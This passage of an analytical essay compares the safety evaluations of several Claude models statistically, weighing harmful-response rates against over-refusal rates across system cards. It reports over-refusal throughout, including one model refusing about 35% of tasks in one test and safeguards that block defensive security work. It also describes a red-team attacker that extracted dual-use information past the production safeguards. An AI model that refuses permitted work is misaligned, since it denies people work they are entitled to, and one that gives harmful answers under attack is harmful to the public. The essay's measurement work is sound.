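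The correlation between safety and capability scores also depends on the metric. In R-Judge, one benchmark in that study, models label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of +0.71 with average accuracy on the two kinds of record, but only +0.16 with accuracy on the safe ones. Ren and colleagues found an even larger difference between two standard measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so it partly measures capability.

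The evidence doesn't support treating a model's safety score for refusing harmful requests as just a measure of its capability. Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety from one developer to another. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, averaging −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for jailbreaks. Harmful responses rise with capability in Anthropic's three models, but that pattern may therefore not hold for other developers or for Anthropic's next release.

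## Measurement error and changing tests

The two published rates are estimates from a limited set of prompts, and another set would give slightly different numbers. None of these indicators accounts for that variation. Developers also revise their prompts, graders and settings between reports, so a model's rates can change even if the model stays the same.

### Which gaps exceed the margins

Anthropic prints a margin after most of its rates, such as 0.47% ± 0.08%. These margins look like 95% intervals, which extend about two standard errors on either side of the rate. On the September card's election test, Mythos 5.1 failed on one of 300 harmful prompts, or 0.33%. This gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.33 points, and the published margin of 0.66 is about twice that.

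If two rates have independent margins m₁ and m₂, the margin on their difference is √(m₁² + m₂²). For the two Fable models, in percentage points:

| Rate | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Gap | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, claude.ai | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.46 ± 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Over-refusal, claude.ai | 0.34 ± 0.06 | 0.59 ± 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Harmful, API | 5.33 ± 0.73 | 3.06 ± 0.21 | 2.27 | 0.76 |
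| Over-refusal, API | 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 | at least 0.01 |

The two models' harmful-response rates on claude.ai are statistically indistinguishable. Even if the published rates were exactly right, repeating the test would reverse the models' order about 43% of the time. The gap in over-refusal on claude.ai is more than twice its margin of error, and the gap in harmful responses on the API is three times its margin. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would probably narrow these margins, because a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and those shared errors cancel.

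Anthropic gives no margin of error for Fable 5.1's 0% over-refusal rate on the API. The usual formula yields a margin of zero when there are no failures, but the true rate could still be above zero. With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. Anthropic doesn't publish n for this test, but for a simple proportion, its margins on harmful responses correspond to about 3,600 independent answers from Fable 5.1 and 26,000 from Fable 5. If the benign test of Fable 5.1 also had about 3,600 independent answers, the model's true over-refusal rate could be as high as 0.08%, eight times the estimate for Fable 5.

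### Verdicts that depend on 0.01

For someone who uses only claude.ai or only the API, the two Fable models are incomparable because of a 0.01-point difference that can't be distinguished from chance. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 has the higher harmful-response rate and would otherwise dominate. On the API, Fable 5 has the higher over-refusal rate and would otherwise dominate.

The comparison of the full sets is more reliable, because both epsilon values (0.33 and 0.25) are well above their margins of error. Fable 5.1 is also reliably better than Sonnet 5, since its claude.ai point is better than both of Sonnet 5's points by more than the margins. Fable 5's advantage over Sonnet 5 is less certain, because it depends on either a gap of 0.27 in harmful responses on the API, which barely exceeds the margin of 0.26, or a tie at 0.59% between two over-refusal rates.

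Chance errors can also create dominance where none exists. Suppose an analyst tests one model twice in the same configuration, and the errors in the two rates are independent. The first result would beat the second on both rates a quarter of the time, and the second would beat the first on both rates another quarter of the time. One result would therefore appear to dominate the other in half of such pairs.

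### Recomputing an indicator many times

Resampling shows how much an indicator's value owes to the particular prompts in the test. With the answers to each prompt, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Draw prompts at random from the test, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Some prompts will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute every model's rates from its existing answers to the drawn prompts.
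3. Recompute the indicator.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and record how often each model leads.

The draws should keep related items together. Anthropic's new test of influence operations, for example, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Conversations from the same scenario resemble each other, so the analyst should draw whole scenarios rather than individual conversations. This resemblance also makes the test less precise than one with 160 unrelated conversations.

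Outsiders don't have the individual answers, but they can approximate the result by letting each rate vary within its published margin. The table below does this for the two Fable models, treating the errors as independent and normally distributed and Fable 5.1's 0% as exact:

| Indicator | Leader | Lead | Margin on the lead | Repeats in which the leader stays ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (10, 10) | Fable 5 | 0.15 | 1.11 | 60% |
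| Dominance move | Fable 5 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 81% |
| Additive epsilon | Fable 5 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 86% |
| R2 from (0, 0) | Fable 5.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 98% |
| Average linear cost | Fable 5.1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 99% |

None of Fable 5's three leads is distinguishable from chance, while both of Fable 5.1's leads slightly exceed their margins of error. Hypervolume is the least certain measure because it multiplies the lowest harmful-response rate, along with any error in it, by nearly the full height of the reference region. An error of 0.08 in that rate changes Fable 5.1's area by 0.77, which is five times the difference between the two models' areas. Measured from (100, 100), Fable 5 would stay ahead in only 51% of repeats.

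These percentages cover sampling error alone and take the exchange rate, the weights and the reference point as given.

### Dominance with a tolerance

Another remedy is to ignore gaps up to some tolerance δ. One set covers another within δ exactly when its additive epsilon value is δ or less, so the same epsilon values can be used to check any tolerance.

With a tolerance of 0.11 points, Fable 5.1 is better than Fable 5 on claude.ai and worse on the API, and the two models remain incomparable on the full sets. With a tolerance of 0.12 points, Fable 5 becomes better than Opus 5.

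A tolerance has two drawbacks. Small losses can add up over several releases, even if each is within the tolerance. And if the tolerance equals the margin of error, a developer who tests on fewer prompts gets a wider tolerance and can more easily claim to match a rival.

Evaluators can deal with small tests by setting a tolerance based on what matters to users, then requiring the whole interval for the difference to lie within it. Medical researchers use this approach, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1's harmful-response rate is 0.01 ± 0.11 points above Fable 5's. A buyer who would tolerate an increase of 0.2 points can therefore be fairly confident that Fable 5.1 is within that limit, but a buyer who would tolerate only 0.05 points can't.

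### Why the best of many noisy points look too good

Suppose a developer tries ten system prompts that all give a model the same true rates, 2% harmful responses and 1% over-refusal. The measured rates have standard errors of 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points. The lowest of ten normally distributed estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value, so the lowest measured rates will be about 1.54% for harmful responses and 0.69% for over-refusal.

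The developer then plots the ten points and keeps those that no other point dominates. If the two errors are independent, the expected number of points kept is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. The chart will typically show about three points on a falling curve, so the system prompts will seem to offer a choice between safety and helpfulness. But they all share one true operating point, and the curve is entirely due to chance errors. With 100 system prompts, about five points would remain and the best harmful-response rate would appear to be 1.25%.

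Re-testing on fresh prompts removes the bias, whereas testing more configurations doesn't necessarily help, because each one is another chance of a lucky result. To keep some prompts fresh, the developer splits them at random into two halves, picks the undominated configurations using one half, and reports their rates on the other. In the example, the chosen configurations would again average 2% and 1%. The developer should report all of them, including any that are dominated on the second half, because dropping those would be selecting again. Using half the prompts widens each margin by a factor of about 1.4.

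Anthropic reports two fixed configurations for most models, so it isn't picking points from a long list. A milder version of the problem can arise when a developer uses test results to word a system prompt. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai prompt to discourage advice on drug doses and combinations, and found that this significantly improved the model's behaviour on its single-request test. If Anthropic had found the weakness using the same test questions, new questions might show a smaller gain.

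### Attainment functions

Resampling an indicator gives a range for one number. An attainment function keeps the whole chart. For any target pair of rates z, it gives the probability that a set has at least one point that weakly dominates z:

α(z) = P(some point in X weakly dominates z),

where X is the random set of points that one complete run produces. Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca (2011), in *The Relationship Between the Covered Fraction, Completeness and Hypervolume Indicators*, describe this function for optimisation algorithms whose results vary from run to run. The estimate is simple to compute. If an analyst runs the test n times, α(z) is the share of runs that reach z.

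For language models, X is the set of rates from one test of all the configurations. Using the published margins in place of repeated runs, and the same assumptions as before, the chances for the two Fable models are:

| Target (harmful, over-refusal) | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| (3.2, 0.1) | 0.00 | 0.90 |

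Fable 5.1 reaches strict targets on both rates more reliably, and only Fable 5 can reach a very low over-refusal rate with about 3% harmful responses. None of these values depends on a reference point, but the resulting map of the chart doesn't rank the models.

A reference point is used only when someone condenses the map into one number. Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca show that the average hypervolume over many runs is the integral of α(z) over the region bounded by the reference point. If the integral weights each target by the probability that a buyer has those limits, it gives the chance that a buyer with uncertain limits accepts a model with uncertain rates.

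The basic function treats each target separately. A second-order attainment function gives the probability of reaching two targets in the same run, such as (0.5, 0.5) for a consumer product and (3.2, 0.1) for programmers. Fable 5.1 reliably misses the programmer target and Fable 5 nearly always misses the consumer target, so neither has much chance of reaching both. Higher-order functions cover more targets at once, but in 2011 Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca knew of no practical use of orders above two, because the computation was too hard.

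Repeated runs on the same prompts show only the randomness in a model's answers. To include the variation that comes from which prompts are in the test, the analyst also has to resample the prompts.

### The same models in two system cards

Sampling error assumes that the test stays the same, but Anthropic's routine updates change it from card to card. The size of this effect is visible in the figures for the four models that appear in both Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 and the September card for Fable 5.1. Of their 14 overall rates for single requests, 11 are identical. The other three, in percent, are:

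| Model and product | Rate | July | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, API | Harmful | 3.35 ± 0.15 | 3.33 ± 0.15 |
| Fable 5, claude.ai | Harmful | 1.49 ± 0.14 | 0.46 ± 0.07 |
| Fable 5, claude.ai | Over-refusal | 0.49 ± 0.07 | 0.59 ± 0.08 |

Anthropic almost certainly reused the old results, so the identical figures don't prove that the test is stable. If Anthropic had collected new answers, Fable 5's API rate would have matched the old one to two decimal places only about 3% of the time, and 11 exact matches would be extremely unlikely.

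Fable 5's harmful-response rate on claude.ai fell by more than two-thirds between July and September, far more than sampling error could explain, and this changes several verdicts. In July, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 were incomparable because Sonnet 5's 0.80% on claude.ai was lower than any rate Fable 5 had. In September, Fable 5 is better than Sonnet 5. On claude.ai alone, Opus 5 narrowly dominated Fable 5 in July, but in September Fable 5's rate is a full percentage point lower than Opus 5's.

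Comparing Fable 5's figures from the July card with Fable 5.1's from the September card would suggest that the new model cut harmful responses on claude.ai by 1.02 points. The September card's figures for both models show no improvement. Mixing the cards would also raise Fable 5's epsilon value from 0.25 to 1.02 while leaving Fable 5.1's at 0.33, which would put Fable 5.1 well ahead.

Neither card explains the change. Fable 5's API rates stayed the same, but on claude.ai harmful responses fell and refusals rose slightly. A stricter system prompt would have this effect. Anthropic described Fable 5's original results as a "point-in-time snapshot" because it updates system prompts and classifiers separately from models. Constantin reported that Fable 5's biology blocks were loosened in August, between the two cards, but fewer blocks would not reduce harmful responses.

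The June results for Fable 5 came from tests with its classifiers and model switching active. The September card describes tests without these safeguards, but its API figures for Fable 5 are the same as June's, so they may also come from tests with the safeguards active. This probably matters little, because Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards, had a harmful-response rate only 0.15 points lower on the API, with a margin of error of 0.29 points.

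### Graders, prompts and thinking settings

Test changes can affect some models more than others. For its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic switched the model that grades answers from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4.6. The old grader tended to give extreme scores, while the new one gives more scores in the middle, so moderate violations that used to pass as harmless now count as harmful. Such a change most hurts models that refuse the main request but then supply related details, as Fable 5.1 does with illegal substances.

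In June, Anthropic kept the grader but replaced its prompts about violence, with more emphasis on planning attacks and less on rhetoric. It also changed how it reports thinking. In May, each rate was an average of results with and without thinking. From June, models that users can run only with thinking have thinking-only results. Harmful-response rates on the API, in percent, changed as follows:

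| Model | May | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.82 | 2.29 | +0.47 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.02 | 2.54 | +0.52 |
| Mythos Preview | 2.77 | 4.14 | +1.37 |

The new prompts probably account for most of the rise of about half a point for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, because the results for both models were still averaged. The rise was larger for Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. The switch to thinking-only results for that model may explain this, though the new prompts may also have been harder for it than for the other models.

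The update is large enough to reverse the comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 scored 2.91% in June, which looks like a small regression of 0.14 points from Mythos Preview's May score but is an improvement of 1.23 points on Mythos Preview's June score.

A model's two operating points can also differ in their thinking settings. Opus 5's API figures combine results with and without thinking, while on claude.ai thinking is always on. The distance between its two points therefore reflects the thinking setting as well as the system prompt.

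### Scores close to the limit

A test can't distinguish models well when their scores are nearly perfect. On the single-request election test without a system prompt, Fable 5 scored a perfect (0, 0) and Mythos 5.1 scored (0.33, 0), so Fable 5 dominates only because of one answer out of 300. A model with a true failure rate of 1% could still get a perfect score on 300 prompts.

Harder tests would help, but they become too easy as models improve. Anthropic introduced a more difficult set of single requests with Claude Opus 4.6 and retired it by May 2026, because recent models scored at or near the maximum on both its harmful and benign prompts.

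Scores on long conversations still have room to improve, but their margins of error are wide. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout the conversation in 60% (± 14 points) of conversations about suicide and self-harm on the API, compared with 58% (± 14 points) for Fable 5. With margins this wide, a real difference of ten points could easily go unnoticed.

### Which comparisons across cards are sound

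The safest comparison is between models that a developer tested together, with the same prompts, grader and thinking rule. Models in the same table weren't necessarily tested this way. In the Sonnet 5 card at the end of June, Anthropic revised the reported over-refusal rate on claude.ai from 0.49% to 0.55% for Opus 4.8 and from 0.91% to 0.99% for Sonnet 4.6, while Fable 5's stayed at 0.49%. Anthropic had by then withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a US export control directive, so it left both out of a revised test on tracking and surveillance.

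Comparing one model's figures in two cards helps measure changes in the test or the product, but it doesn't show whether a newer model is better.

To compare two models that never appear in the same card, a reader can use a third model that appears in both cards. Opus 4.7 had a harmful-response rate of 2.57% on the API in May, and Mythos 5 had 2.91% in June, so Mythos 5 looks worse by 0.34 points. But Opus 4.7 was 0.55 points worse than Opus 4.8 in May, while Mythos 5 was only 0.37 points worse than Opus 4.8 in June. Using Opus 4.8 as the link therefore puts Mythos 5 ahead by 0.18 points. Using Sonnet 4.6 gives a lead of 0.13, and using Mythos Preview gives 1.03. All three links reverse the direct comparison, but the estimated lead varies widely because the June changes didn't affect every model equally. For Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, testing it together with Fable 5.1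 would give much better evidence than any such link.

As far as the published figures show, the September comparison of Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 is sound on claude.ai, because Fable 5's changed results suggest that Anthropic tested it again. On the API, the comparison uses Fable 5's June results. The 2.27-point gap in harmful responses is still larger than the biggest shift between cards in any model's overall API rate, which was 1.37 points for Mythos Preview. The 0.01-point gap in over-refusal is so small that even a minor change in the test could erase it.

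## Which model version is better, and for whom

Anthropic's September figures give two operating points for each of four Claude models, which makes six pairs of models. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both dominate Sonnet 5, which settles two pairs. For the other four, an analyst has to rely on indicators. Nearly all of them rank both Fable models above Opus 5, but they give different orders for the two Fable models and for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Using them also means assuming that someone can choose between a model's configurations, which most users can't.

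### The four undecided pairs

At k = 1, where a point of harmful responses counts as much as a point of over-refusal, the shortfalls in percentage points are (lower is better):

| Pair | Epsilon, first model | Epsilon, second model | Dominance move, first model | Dominance move, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 | 0.33 | **0.25** | 0.34 | **0.26** |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 | **0.25** | 0.99 | **0.25** | 1.21 |
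| Fable 5 and Opus 5 | **0.12** | 1.00 | **0.12** | 1.46 |
| Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | **0.66** | 1.07 | **0.66** | 1.45 |

Both indicators pick the same leader in every row. How long each leader stays ahead as k changes is more informative:

| Leader at k = 1 | Rival | Ahead on epsilon | Ahead on dominance move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | k below 9.1 | k below 8.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | k below 4.0 or above 12.8 | Every k |
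| Fable 5 | Opus 5 | k below 8.3 or above 20 | Every k |
| Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | k above 0.62 | k above 0.46 |

The verdicts against Opus 5 are the most robust. Both Fable models also beat it on R2, average linear cost and hypervolume from (10, 10), where each scores about 94 and Opus 5 scores 84. The exceptions under epsilon arise because epsilon counts only the largest gap. At k = 5, Fable 5.1's largest shortfall is 0.25 points of over-refusal, which counts as 1.25 and so exceeds Opus 5's largest, 0.99 points of harmful responses. Opus 5 also refuses 0.13 points more than Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, but this smaller gap doesn't affect the result.

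Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are much closer than they appear in the table for k = 1. Sonnet 5 gives fewer harmful responses on both the API and claude.ai, and Opus 5 refuses less on both. For someone who thinks a point of harmful responses is twice as bad as a point of over-refusal (k = 0.5), Sonnet 5 is ahead on epsilon, with 0.54 to Opus 5's 0.66. The hypervolume result again depends on the reference point. Opus 5 leads 16.5 to 16.1 from (5, 5), but Sonnet 5 leads 84.2 to 83.8 from (10, 10). R2 and the average linear cost also rank this pair differently.

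The four models form two tiers, with the Fable models above Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The order within each tier depends on the indicator and on k.

None of these pairs compares an Opus model with its predecessor, but Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 does. On that card, Opus 4.8 scores (1.21, 0.55) on claude.ai and (2.54, 0.35) on the API, with the harmful-response rate first. Opus 5 gives more harmful responses and refuses less in both places. Opus 5 leads by 0.25 to 0.26 on epsilon, while Opus 4.8 leads by 0.34 to 0.37 on dominance move. Both leads are well within the margin of error. The update moved the model along the frontier, and these indicators can't show whether that was an improvement.

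### One configuration at a time

In the kind of optimisation that Li and colleagues describe, a program produces a set of solutions and the decision maker then picks a favourite. For example, an engineer who gets 50 bridge designs can build any one of them. A set is therefore judged by its best solutions, and adding a bad one does no harm.

Most people who use Claude aren't in the engineer's position. Someone on claude.ai gets Anthropic's system prompt and can't remove it. For people like that, only the points from the same configuration are relevant:

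| Pair | On claude.ai | On the API without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 dominates | Incomparable |
| Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 | Fable 5.1 dominates | Incomparable |
| Fable 5 and Opus 5 | Incomparable | Fable 5 dominates |
| Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 dominates | Fable 5 dominates |
| Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Incomparable | Incomparable |

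Fable 5 over Sonnet 5 is the only ranking that holds both on claude.ai and on the API without a system prompt. Fable 5.1 is better than Sonnet 5 when the results are taken as a set, but only because of its result on claude.ai. On the API without a system prompt, its harmful-response rate is two points higher than Sonnet 5's, and a programmer working there doesn't benefit from its claude.ai results.

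The two Fable models are incomparable in both columns only because of the 0.01-point gaps. In practice, Fable 5.1 is better on claude.ai and Fable 5 is better on the API. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, judges the newer model's safety on single requests to be a little worse but "basically fine". "A little worse" is accurate for the API, but on claude.ai there is no measurable change from Fable 5.

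### Who chooses, and from what

Suppose that each person adds up a model's harmful-response rate and k times its over-refusal rate, and wants the lowest total. Whether Fable 5.1 or Fable 5 is better then depends on what that person can choose:

| Person | Available configurations | Fable 5.1 is better if |
|---|---|---|
| User of claude.ai | claude.ai only | k is above 0.04 |
| Programmer who adds no system prompt | API only | k is above 227 |
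| Developer who can use either setup | Both | k is between 0.04 and 7.8, or above 227 |

A claude.ai user would prefer Fable 5 only if they considered one point of harmful responses worse than 25 points of over-refusal. A programmer who adds no system prompt would prefer Fable 5.1 only if they held an equally extreme view in the other direction. The choice is therefore easy for both, and neither needs a set indicator.

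The developer in the last row is the closest match to the decision maker that the indicators assume. Yet over most of the plausible range, the developer would rank the versions differently from epsilon and dominance move, because those two indicators count only shortfalls.

Real developers have more freedom than that, since they write their own system prompts. Anthropic encourages them to add safeguards comparable to those in its own prompt where minors or bad actors may be among the users. Such a developer can judge a prompt by how far it reduces harmful responses for each point of over-refusal it adds. With Anthropic's prompt, that reduction is 14.3 points in Fable 5.1, 5.8 in Opus 5, 4.5 in Fable 5 and 2.7 in Sonnet 5. A developer whose k is 10 would therefore add the prompt to Fable 5.1 but not to the other three. These ratios come from one prompt, though. A banking app or a tutoring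 service would use quite different wording, and no published table gives its operating point.

Unlike the engineer with 50 designs, a regulator may care about each model's highest harmful-response rate, because people who want a harmful answer will look for the configuration most likely to give one. Fable 5 has the lowest such rate at 3.06%, followed by Sonnet 5 (3.33%), Opus 5 (3.66%) and Fable 5.1 (5.33%). Fable 5.1 therefore ranks below a model that it beats under dominance between sets.

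This reversal does not depend on the particular numbers. Adding a configuration can never lower a set's score under any Pareto-compliant indicator, but for the regulator it can never lower the risk and may raise it. For example, a developer who released a model with no safety training as one more option would score no worse on hypervolume, epsilon or dominance move.

The regulator should also want figures for the whole product, which the September rates don't provide because they leave out the safeguards Anthropic adds in production. Anthropic reports that the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with those safeguards in place, using 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. The attacker extracted useful information on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. This is reassuring about the subjects those safeguards cover, but the test was part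 of Anthropic's assessment of cyber safeguards, and most of Fable 5.1's gap to Opus 5 concerns illegal substances.

Safeguards can reverse the order on refusals too, where Fable 5.1 otherwise leads. Anthropic also took a sample of cybersecurity traffic, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how often each model's safeguards blocked them. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked these sessions far less often than Fable 5's did, but more often than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. A company whose business is patching software might therefore find Fable 5.1 more obstructive than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even though it beats both on the standard test.

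### Mixing two configurations

If a developer can apply the system prompt to any random share of conversations, and not just to half, the available points fill the straight line between a model's two configurations. Allowing every such mixture changes the epsilon values at k = 1 as follows:

| Pair | Published points only | With all mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 | 0.33 and **0.25** | **0.14** and 0.20 |
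| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 | **0.25** and 0.99 | **0.03** and 0.99 |
| Fable 5 and Opus 5 | **0.12** and 1.00 | **−0.08** and 1.00 |
| Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | **0.66** and 1.07 | 0.66 and **0.60** |

The order reverses in both disputed pairs. Fable 5 also becomes better than Opus 5 in the strict sense. For example, if a developer left the system prompt out of 30% of conversations, Fable 5 would average (1.24, 0.42), which beats Opus 5's claude.ai point of (1.46, 0.47) on both rates. The same is true for any share from 21% to 38%. Fable 5.1 comes within 0.03 points of beating Opus 5 on both rates.

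Whether to count mixtures depends on whether anyone would use them, and there are good reasons not to use them. Two people who send the same request could get different treatment for no reason they could discover. A persistent user can also try again. Suppose a model always gives a certain harmful answer without the system prompt and never gives it with the prompt. If 30% of conversations lack the prompt, someone who starts five conversations has an 83% chance of getting the answer at least once, since 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. The developer could instead fix the choice for each account, but people can open more than one account. Retrying also helps people with benign requests, so the mixture's over-refusal rate overstates how many of them never get an answer. Mixing also makes no difference to a regulator who looks at the worst configuration.

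Developers do combine configurations, but they select by content instead of at random, as with the redirects from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes. Selection of this kind can do much better than the straight line. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of harmful requests and 5% of benign ones, and only the flagged requests go to Fable 5.1 with its claude.ai prompt. If flagging is otherwise unrelated to how the model would answer, the harmful-response rate is

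0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × 5.33 = 1.44

and the over-refusal rate is 0.05 × 0.34 = 0.02. A random mixture with the same harmful-response rate would have an over-refusal rate of 0.27%. A classifier that flagged benign and harmful requests equally often would do no better than a coin. So the straight line is a reasonable floor for what a developer could achieve with two configurations, but it's a poor estimate of what a good classifier would add.

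### The case for a single score

All this detail is awkward for anyone who just wants to know which model to use. A league table needs an order, and a chart of progress over several years needs one quantity on its vertical axis. Software that tunes a model automatically has to determine whether each change was an improvement. A unary indicator orders any collection of sets. Pairwise indicators can be computed without knowing the true front, but they give only relative quality, as Tanabe and Li (2023) point out in *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point*.

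The argument is strongest for tuning, where the developer chooses the objective, can set k in advance, and doesn't have to persuade anyone else that k is right. Even there, the score doesn't have to be unary, since Wang and colleagues trained a model on pairwise epsilon values.

R2 also works fairly well for tracking progress. Measured from (0, 0), at a stated k and on an unchanged test, it gives each model a score that later releases can't alter. But a flat line could mean either that nothing changed or that harmful responses fell while refusals rose. Plotting the two rates separately would distinguish these cases and adds only one line to the chart.

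League tables are harder to defend, because their readers have different aims. Tanabe and Li reviewed 14 indicators that take a user's preferences into account and found that the ranking of algorithms depended on which one they used. Part of the reason was that the designers of these indicators had different regions of the front in mind. (In that literature a "reference point" is a set of values that the user hopes for, the opposite of hypervolume's bad corner.)

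The same problem arises in capability league tables. Fable 5 switches to Opus 4.8 for some answers, so the evaluators behind several tables had to decide what to score. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's, producing a blended score. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, published one score that included those answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the evaluators made a separate comparison on tasks without any switch. The blended score suits a customer who doesn't mind which model does the job. A biologist whose questions nearly always trigger the safeguards would learn more from Vals AI's two scores.

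A single score can be fair if it corresponds to a preference that its reader would recognize. Li and colleagues give the example of software testers, who may want their tests to cover all of the code first and to be cheap second. The equivalent here is to set a ceiling on harmful responses and then compare over-refusal. The lowest over-refusal rates (%) that meet each ceiling are:

| Ceiling on harmful responses | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
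|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **0.34** | 0.59 | None | 1.54 |
| 2% | **0.34** | 0.59 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| 3.5% | 0.34 | **0.01** | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 6% | **0.00** | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.59 |

A hospital that sets its ceiling at 1% gets a clear answer without any exchange rate. But the score can jump when the ceiling changes slightly. Lowering the ceiling from 3.5% to 3% raises Fable 5's figure from 0.01% to 0.59%, because its API point, at 3.06%, no longer qualifies. Like the set indicators, the table assumes that the buyer can use either configuration.

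### A better way to report results

Developers already run most of the tests that a fair comparison needs, so better reporting would mostly mean publishing more of what they have.

Developers should test every model in the same settings, perhaps five, ranging from no system prompt to a very strict one. The number of settings must be the same for all models because extra points raise a model's score on most set indicators. Developers should keep these prompts fixed from one release to the next and add the current product prompt. If they also test the old model with the new prompt and the new model with the old one, they can separate the effect of better instructions from that of a better model. They should report results with and without thinking in separate rows, do the same for results with and without production safeguards, and count any answers from a fallback model separately.

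Developers should test old and new models together, using the same grader, and give the date of each run in the model card. Without the dates, readers can't tell a fresh result from a reused one.

Counts would be more useful than percentages with margins, especially counts for each prompt set that show how the two models' failures overlap. Suppose that an old model fails on 300 of 10,000 harmful prompts and a new one fails on 270. If we treat these results as separate samples, the difference is 30 ± 46, which could easily be chance. But if the card also shows that 200 of the failures were on the same prompts, then 100 prompts tripped only the old model and 70 only the new one. The margin shrinks to ± 26, so the improvement is probably real. Counts by subject would help as well. Anthropic attributes Opus 5.5's slightly lower harmless response rate mainly to prompts about illegal substances,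 a subject that also worsened Fable 5.1's results. A reader who thinks the graders are too strict about harm reduction could leave that subject out and recompute the rates.

Finally, a card should give a verdict for a range of k and for each kind of user, including those for whom the new model is worse. The card for Fable 5.1 could report in one sentence that the model is better than Fable 5 on claude.ai for any k above 0.04, worse on the API without a system prompt for any k below 227, and better for a developer who can use both setups if k is between 0.04 and 7.8.
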